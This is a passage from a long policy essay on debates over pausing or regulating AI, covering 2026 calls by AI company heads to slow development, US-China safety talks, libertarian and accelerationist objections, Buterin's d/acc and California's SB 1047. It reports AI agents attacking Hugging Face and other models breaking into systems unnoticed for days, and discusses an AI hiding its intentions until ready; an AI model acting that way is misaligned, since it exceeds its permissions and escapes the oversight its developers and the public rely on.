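One worry about a pause was that AI development would catch up suddenly when it ended. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If companies stopped training for six months while chip deliveries continued, their next models could use about twice as much compute as their last, and people would face all at once changes they might otherwise have studied in stages. MIRI's treaty would carry this risk for much longer, because it lets factories keep making chips. If the treaty broke down after ten years, all the chips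 made in that time could be used for training.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a broader case against a pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. She argued that safety researchers need advanced models to learn from, and that a pause that wasn't global would move development to countries with looser rules. Scher and colleagues agree with her about partial pauses, which is why their treaty covers every country. They answer her first argument less well, since researchers under the treaty would have to spend decades learning from existing systems.

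Reformers also worried about credibility. In a January 2026 essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blamed the backlash against AI safety on people who had spoken in "quasi-religious" terms and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz called this a straw man and a way of ruling out strong measures by making their supporters seem strange. Events in 2023 partly support him. Critics in Washington dismissed the network's concerns as science fiction when most of its members were asking only for reporting rules or licences, so modest requests had not given it much credibility.

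PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organised street protests for a global treaty. Holly Elmore, who leads its American sister organisation, had worked at an effective altruist research group and urged effective altruists to campaign among the public. She and her allies argued that politicians would never treat a halt as possible if the people who privately wanted one kept asking for less. Scher and colleagues add that modest rules don't address their central fear, because an official who licenses AI models would have to tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, and nobody knows how to do that.

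Both groups could be right about different things. Testing and reporting reduce some risks now, and inspectors who learn to track chips under a reporting law could later do the same under a treaty. The groups conflict more sharply over money, staff and politicians' attention, which each wanted for its own programme.

It is unclear how many people are on each side. Signatures are a poor guide because there is no record of those who disagree with an appeal. The survey that Scher and colleagues cite covered AI researchers in general, 38% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. That measures fear, and Karnofsky's essay shows that someone who fears such an outcome may still not want to campaign for a pause.

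### The companies change their minds

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about that summer, which made progress much faster, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet.

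Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company should give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which bank supervisors sometimes have, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and insisted that pacing did not mean halting.

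*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised evaluators with the same access. The next day, he added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to start, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express). Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". He had already proposed an industry body that would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Business Standard).

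Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his reply nor Altman's fully supported the plan. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

The evaluators are the most useful part of this, because someone who works inside a company can see what happens before a model is released. The rest is vague, since Amodei did not say how fast was too fast, and companies that expect to profit from a new model will disagree about the answer. In November he proposed a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, but he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues would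 regard that concern as the best reason for a treaty with China.

### Washington and Beijing

Governments at first showed little interest in Amodei's plan. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

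Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

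A hotline would be useful because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the two countries have announced no limit on training, no count of chips and no inspections. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Amodei supports both export controls and cooperation with China. Both may be possible together, since rivals have signed arms control treaties before, but the export controls give Chinese officials an obvious reason to suspect that an American proposal to slow down is meant to hold China back.

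### Appeals or events?

Events explain why the companies changed their minds when they did better than the appeals do. Three and a half years of letters had not persuaded Amodei, and he named the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. After an incident that he said he had felt "viscerally", Altman told a podcast that society might need more time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two researchers had also resigned from Anthropic with public warnings shortly before the September essay.

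The attack was only part of the cause. In June, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were too slow for AI. The employees' statement came out a week after OpenAI admitted its agents' role, but its argument is about automated research and does not mention the attack. The two communities had supplied vocabulary and evaluators before the companies wanted them. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement and suggested METR, an organisation that grew out of the communities, as an evaluator.

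Trump and Xi had discussed AI regulation in May, and officials were already planning talks for September when the Washington Examiner published *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) on 21 July, the day OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the attack. Neither the attack nor Amodei's essay, then, started the American talks with China. The incidents may have made the talks more urgent, but the two governments were competing over AI and had their own reasons to discuss it.

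Amodei maintains that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them, on his account, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair answer to people who wanted the time for alignment research, but a government could have begun counting chips, training inspectors or working out how to verify what a data centre is doing without an advanced model. In July 2026 the employees were still asking for someone to develop those tools.

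## The libertarian and accelerationist case against regulation

Many people who want governments to slow AI down began as libertarians who wanted technology to advance faster. Some of their fiercest opponents come from the same circles and oppose regulating AI with an argument that both sides accept for most other technologies.

### A shared past

In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in California, started a magazine called *Extropy*, and a mailing list followed in 1991. The Extropians wanted longer lives, better minds and very little government. One of their principles was "spontaneous order", a phrase associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets coordinate people without anyone in charge. Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote to the list. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Hanson and Yudkowsky started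 the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, the predecessor of LessWrong, a forum for people worried about AI.

Peter Thiel fitted easily into this group when he was funding Yudkowsky's institute, but he later turned against it. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. His political argument is that people who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will hand power to a world government, which he fears more than the catastrophe.

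The effective altruists who arrived later had different politics. In a 2019 Rethink Priorities survey, about 72% of them placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. In early surveys of LessWrong readers, around three in ten called themselves libertarians. But effective altruists often side with libertarians on particular rules. Open Philanthropy paid for campaigns to make housing easier to build, and in 2020 effective altruists supported 1Day Sooner, which wanted regulators to let volunteers be deliberately infected with COVID-19 to speed up vaccine trials.

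They make an exception for extinction because the usual substitutes for regulation stop working. When an ordinary product is dangerous, customers leave, victims sue, and rivals learn from the mistake. If an AI accident killed 100 million people, the harm would be $700 trillion at the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about a seven-hundredth of that, and if everybody died, no court would be left to make it pay anything. Its owners would keep the profits from taking the risk but bear almost none of the worst loss.

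### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle. Under the mild version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, issued by scientists and activists in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

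Thierer allows restrictions if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Beckstead and Ord accept that most technology needs no special caution. The two sides therefore disagree about who has to prove what and how much proof is enough, more than about whether government may ever act.

Thierer's default comes largely from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in the 1980s that societies become safer by making small mistakes and learning from them. If a government forbids a trial until someone has shown it to be safe, nobody can gain the experience needed to show that. He thought it was usually better for a society to be rich and adaptable than to try to foresee each danger.

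In a March 2023 essay, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly argued that the consequences of AI are as unpredictable now as those of the printing press were in the 15th century. He is equally sceptical of people who predict doom and people who predict paradise, and concludes that since stopping isn't a realistic option, societies should go ahead and try to make the best of it. But not knowing the consequences is no more a reason to speed up than to slow down, so his conclusion depends largely on his other beliefs, that growth is very valuable and that China would continue anyway.

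Hanson also disagrees with Yudkowsky on a more specific point, which they debated on their blog in 2008. He expects many AI systems to improve side by side, much as companies and countries do, so that no single one suddenly overtakes the rest. People would then see small failures before large ones and could respond through ordinary law. In 2023 he proposed a form of strict liability in which a developer would pay extra damages if an accident had several of the features that people fear in a runaway AI. Because the penalty applies to accidents people survive, it partly addresses the problem that a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

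### Thermodynamics and evolution

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began with a Twitter post in May 2022 by someone using the name Beff Jezos, who admits that it was partly a joke. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the chip company Extropic. The movement's name was a jab at effective altruism, and its followers call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. *The New Atlantis* reports that an informal poll of the followers found a roughly even split between left and right.

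Verdon's argument starts from a result in statistical physics. For a very small system in contact with its surroundings,

P(process) ÷ P(reverse process) = e^(heat released ÷ kT),

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore enormously more likely to happen than to undo itself. Some physicists, notably Jeremy England, have used this to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon sees life, intelligence and markets as successive stages of this process, with AI as the next, and concludes that people should help it along.

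The formula can't support that conclusion, because it compares the chances of two physical processes and has no term for whether either is good. A forest fire, for example, dissipates energy much faster than a forest does. A civilisation of machines that had replaced humans might also use more energy than one that had kept them. Followers of e/acc have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to its founding post, which is quoted in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. Anyone who wants humans to survive could accept the physics and be more worried as a result. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that natural selection among competing AI systems would favour selfish ones, and he treats this as a reason to restrain the competition.

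A better argument uses evolution without the thermodynamics. No one knows in advance which designs, companies or institutions will work, so it is useful to have many and let the bad ones fail. An authority that allows only one approach gets no warning when it has chosen wrongly. This is a good reason to want several AI developers with different methods, but selection works by discarding failures, and if one failure killed everyone, there would be no other human population to carry on.

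E/acc's founders are less reckless than their slogans suggest. Verdon and his co-founder, who uses the name Bayeslord, say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". They object to making fear the main guide to policy and to people who would use that fear to gain power.

### An investor's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) names Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" but relies more on economics than on physics. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen as formalising a position that was already popular among technology executives.

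Andreessen argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, and that technology is its only unlimited source. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. On this view, a rule that reduces AI companies' profits by a dollar costs the public about $49. He lists "existential risk", the precautionary principle and regulatory capture among the ideas he opposes.

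Andreessen's opponents can also use the 2% figure. If a company receives only a small share of the benefits of its technology, there is no reason to think it will bear most of the harms, and if it doesn't, the market will do too little to prevent them. Andreessen also has an obvious financial interest. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false, and economists with nothing to gain have made some of the same arguments for decades.

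Andreessen also had access to lawmakers. Eight days after he published the manifesto, he was due at Chuck Schumer's Senate forum on AI, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast in which he answers questions about it.

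### Delay has victims

Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that any death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". The argument is strong without the word "murder". AI will probably speed up medical research, and if it does, a delay means that some people will die of diseases that would otherwise have had a cure. Regulators tend to ignore these people because, unlike people harmed by a new product, they can't be identified and can't sue. Economists have made the same argument about slow drug approval since the 1970s, and many effective altruists agree.

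Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. The two kinds of loss can be compared, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. About 62 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion alive. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay costs 6.2 million lives. The delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

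6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00076,

or 0.076 percentage points. The result changes in proportion to the length of the delay and to how many deaths AI would prevent.

| Length of delay | Break-even if AI prevents 10% of deaths | Break-even if AI prevents all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.006 points | 0.06 points |
| One year | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| Twenty years | 1.5 points | 15 points |

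Someone who accepts the 10% chance of extinction on which Scher and colleagues base their treaty can easily justify a month of testing before release. Even if AI would abolish death, removing a hundredth of that risk would more than make up for the delay. A year's pause also looks worthwhile if researchers use it well. But if AI would abolish death, a twenty-year halt would have to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, when the total is only 10, so this person should reject the treaty even if it worked perfectly.

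Very few people expect AI to end all deaths as soon as it arrives. Assuming more ordinary medical progress, the twenty-year halt is justified if it removes about a sixth of the danger. The draft treaty would also allow narrow systems, so some medical research could continue, but this exemption would preserve little of the medical benefit if most cures came from general systems able to do science on their own.

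If AI brings only ordinary medical advances, counting years of life rather than lives favours delay, because most of the people saved would be old, while extinction would also kill children. If AI ends ageing, the choice of measure makes little difference, since everyone would stand to lose a very long life. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom examined the choice for people now alive and compared developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He found that a fairly high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it widely.

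The communities usually reply to the delay argument that extinction would be so much worse than anything else. This reply is therefore right about short delays but incomplete for long ones. People who count future generations can still support a twenty-year halt, but those who don't would have to think that the danger is high or the benefits are low.

### Rules outlast their reasons

Another argument against regulation concerns what happens after a law passes.

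1. Officials have to write rules with the knowledge they have at the time. Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to engineers and customers, who can't easily pass it on.
2. A new technology changes quickly, so some of the rules soon become wrong.
3. A company with a bad product loses money and has to change it. An agency with a bad rule usually keeps its budget, and the firms that have learned to live with the rule may defend it.
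4. Bad rules therefore last longer than bad products, and lawmakers should wait until they know more.

Nuclear power is these critics' favourite precedent. Andreessen notes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000. The country has never had more than 112 working reactors. Utilities burned coal and gas instead, and the air pollution killed people. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971, so a much larger programme would probably have saved many more.

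Historians usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, particularly on air pollution, so Andreessen overstates his case when he writes that it was "invented" to stop nuclear power. Tighter safety rules made reactors more expensive, but electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many projects ran badly over budget for other reasons.

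The nuclear precedent also includes weapons. Governments have restricted their spread since the 1960s, and only nine countries have them. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who supports faster technological progress, counts this as a success so far. Permitting nuclear technology by default would have been sensible for power stations but disastrous for bombs, and we can't learn from its history which of these AI is more like.

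The communities have partly accepted the complaint that rules become outdated. Defenders of compute thresholds want officials to be able to revise them, and if-then commitments leave the details of the tests to people who can change them quickly. But permissive rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Once millions of people depend on a product, its makers can afford to lobby for laws that suit them, so regulators who wait for better information may no longer be able to act on it.

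Hayek's point about knowledge also applies less well here than in the markets he studied. A steelmaker can learn from the price of steel how much other people want it, without anyone having to ask them, but an AI company has no price that reflects how much strangers would pay to avoid extinction. Insurance doesn't supply one, because insurers would be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

### Who would control the controlled technology?

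Libertarians fear that rules for AI would concentrate power, even if honest people wrote them. If AI becomes the main source of economic and military power, a law that limits who may build it would leave that power with a few companies and the state. Governments would probably exempt their own armed forces. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders, but AI could replace them. A restriction meant to prevent a permanent disaster might therefore help make a dictatorship permanent. Bostrom's proposal for global surveillance faces the same objection.

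Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster involving superintelligence, and that a safety law would by default exempt both them and the companies that work closely with them. If he is right, a law could restrain only the less dangerous developers.

The communities reply that an unregulated market would also spread power unevenly. Training a leading model already costs more than almost any company can afford, and AI that improves itself could widen the gap between the leader and the rest. Scher and colleagues fear that a handful of people might control a superintelligence even without regulation. Developers can share power by letting anyone download their models' weights, but this gives attackers access too. The release of weights became an issue in the fight over California's SB 1047.

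The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A duty to publish test results takes power away from a company by giving information to everyone else. A licence lets officials choose which companies may operate, and a single international project would put all advanced AI in one place. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI for ten years or let a single company, government or international body monopolise it, and delay won every time. His followers are not a representative sample, but the results suggest that a ban on everyone may be easier to defend than a licence for a few.

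### A danger nobody has observed

The last major argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to point to a harm, or at least to a well-tested theory that predicts one. Nobody has seen an AI system wipe out a species, and clever people have predicted disasters that didn't happen. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. If a small chance of enormous harm were enough to justify a rule, it would justify almost any rule. It could even justify the opposite rule, since a world government might also ruin humanity's future. Cowen has asked people who fear AI to set out their case in formal models that others can examine, as climate scientists do.

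The communities answer that the test is impossible to pass, because an extinction can't be prevented once it has happened. Few people would say that the physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere should have waited for an example.

That answer explains why direct observation is too much to demand, but critics can still ask for some evidence. People who ask for costly rules should be able to say what would change their minds and which early signs they expect. Hanson's view implies that there will be plenty of signs, as accidents grow in size. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to kill everyone could also hide its intentions until it was ready. A policy of waiting is sensible only if Hanson is right about this.

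Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that there is no evidence. The attack on Hugging Face and the similar break-ins by Anthropic's models show that AI systems can cause harm their developers did not intend and fail to notice for days. These incidents killed nobody, and they also fit Hanson's expectation that small failures would come first. They are evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems, but at most a small part of the evidence needed to show extinction risk.

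People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still support regulating it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics who consider a rogue AI very unlikely and want strict rules against biased and exploitative AI. These critics share many policy proposals with the AI safety community, but the paper identifies the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main disagreements between the two groups. A libertarian who rejects regulation based on speculative harms still has to explain what the law should do about harms that have already happened. For these, Thierer would mostly use existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products.

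### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Four of them voted to remove him. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had previously been at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of a British effective altruist charity. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora.

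More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had given no details, so other people supplied a motive. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. To accelerationists, the affair showed what happened when people who feared AI got power over a successful company. It came barely a year after Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse had damaged effective altruism's reputation. Citation Needed credits the affair with bringing the term "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, but warns against treating the whole debate about AI as a contest between accelerationists and effective altruists.

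Later accounts attribute Altman's dismissal mainly to a loss of trust. A law firm interviewed dozens of people and concluded, in findings OpenAI published in March 2024, that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Two months later Toner said in an interview that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not part of the effective altruist circle.

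These witnesses all have something to defend, and OpenAI paid for the law firm's review. But people on opposite sides agree that the dispute was about Altman's honesty, which is fairly good evidence against the theory that it was a plot to stop AI. Effective altruism was still relevant. Sutskever also testified that during the crisis the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, the company closest to the movement, and that Toner was the director who most supported the idea. She has disputed his account. Directors who cared more about profit might also have tolerated Altman's behaviour.

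Whatever the board's motives, its failure hurt the communities' case. OpenAI's structure was supposed to let a few careful people overrule commercial pressure, but in less than a week the board yielded to employees who were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Soon afterwards, in a passage that Unchained quotes, Buterin complained about plans to save the world that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He proposed making the world harder to harm instead.

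### Defensive acceleration

Buterin invented Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, and his gift to the Future of Life Institute paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules on AI. He is also a technological optimist and calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It builds on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, but adds the condition that the protective technology must not give more power to a central authority. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises him for combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

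Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and analysis of social media had caught the two previous threats early enough to stop them, but this time prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Clean indoor air has already slowed the spread of the new virus, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months without any government having to order a lockdown. Buterin thinks freedom survives best where defence is easy, because people who can't protect themselves will sooner or later accept a ruler who promises to protect them.

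This puts him at odds with e/acc, since he thinks undirected acceleration leaves the world exposed if weapons improve faster than defences. Spreading AI widely may prevent one group from dominating everyone else, but it doesn't stop AI from displacing people altogether. He also disagrees with those who would rely on central control, and cites COVID-19, when government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization was slow to admit that the virus was airborne. He thinks a general slowdown gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

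The objection Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time to build the defences, and people will have to slow dangerous development as well. He first considers legal liability, which doesn't depend on a technical threshold. He agreed with the aims of SB 1047 more than many programmers did, but thought the bill was "overfitted" to the AI of its day. He would hold users liable for what they do with AI, along with the companies that build or operate it, and suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm.

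The last suggestion would give every computer owner a reason to secure their machine. But if OpenAI's agents had gone on from their attack on Hugging Face to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face would have been liable even though it was a victim. A small hospital or school could not hope to keep out a swarm of agents built by one of the richest companies in the world.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for all chips, so the bodies could not favour one company or country. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimates, better algorithms would take about 27 months to make up for a 90% cut, so the plan could delay progress for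 roughly as long as he wants. But any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of central power for a philosophy of decentralisation to allow.

The plan also puts Buterin close to the people who want a pause. He would build the brake now and use it only after a warning, which is what the employees of AI companies asked for in July 2026. Unlike Scher and colleagues, he would leave development free until then, but he still wants a brake, which Andreessen does not. His position is strongest for diseases and computer security, where people can describe the defence they need. It is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody knows what would protect people from a mind far more capable than theirs. Buterin's long-term answer is to connect human brains to AI, which may take longer to develop than superintelligence.

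### Progress studies

Progress studies took its name from a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* by Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They wanted researchers to study why living standards and science advance, and how to speed them up. Their followers mostly work on practical obstacles, such as rules that block new homes and power lines, or the way governments fund research. This group overlaps with Buterin's supporters, and *d/acc closing panel* (2024) brought him together with Hanson and Eli Dourado, an economist from the progress movement.

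They disagree with e/acc because they don't think progress happens by itself. Many of them admire Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that used public money to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, regards safety as part of progress, since inventors and engineers had to work to make surgery and flying as safe as they are. They differ from the existential risk community in stressing that stagnation is also dangerous, because a poorer world has less to spend on vaccines or on deflecting an asteroid. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the campaign to regulate AI, announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, including work to remove regulations.

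In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that faster growth might make extinction less likely. As people get richer, another car or holiday means less to them and staying alive means more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. Suppose the dangerous period lasts until incomes have grown eightfold, and each year carries a 0.1% risk. At 2% growth the period lasts 105 years, with a total risk of about 10%, while at 4% it lasts 53 years, with a total risk of about 5%.

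The result holds only if danger comes with each passing year, as it might with nuclear war or an asteroid. If the danger comes instead with each powerful invention, moving faster leaves less time to prepare for the same inventions, and the risk stays the same or rises. Advanced AI looks more like the second kind. This is why someone can want faster growth in almost everything and still want AI companies to slow down, and why people in the progress movement who agree about housing and vaccines disagree about AI.

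## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take care that their models did not cause a catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Within two years California, New York and Illinois had all passed weaker laws that reuse parts of the bill. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported the Illinois law.

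### The sponsors

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and later responded jointly to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Students founded the second sponsor, Encode Justice, in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against corporate power. Campos and Schiff thought the AI safety community had failed to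 make allies of people worried about AI's present harms, but it did find some for SB 1047.

Critics also accused the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from mandatory audits. He said in July 2024 that he would give up his stake.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change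 only with inflation.

The cost test kept the bill from covering smaller firms as computing got cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% from $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $98 million instead of $140 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before and after training, a developer would have had to:

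- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly its training and every copy the developer controlled;
- write and publish a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it;
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings;
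- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees and contractors who told the state about a danger.

The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to stop a violation. Fines would have applied only if a violation had caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, that would have meant fines of up to $10 million and then $30 million.

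Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to put into law what the big AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That fairly describes the safety protocol, which resembles the companies' own policies. But a company can revise its own policy at any time, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found its precautions inadequate.

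### What the amendments removed

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have set up a state body to oversee the development of covered models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Developers would have had to certify to this body, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. Early versions also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, regardless of what they had cost.

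In June Wiener added the $100 million test. In August he dropped the oversight body and the perjury clause, and kept only a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations. He also removed the power to fine a company before its conduct had caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the standard courts already use in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

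Anthropic had asked for many of the August amendments. In July it had offered to support the bill if legislators removed the new agency and concentrated on punishing companies for actual catastrophes. After the amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, and he did not formally endorse it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill.

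### The objections and the text

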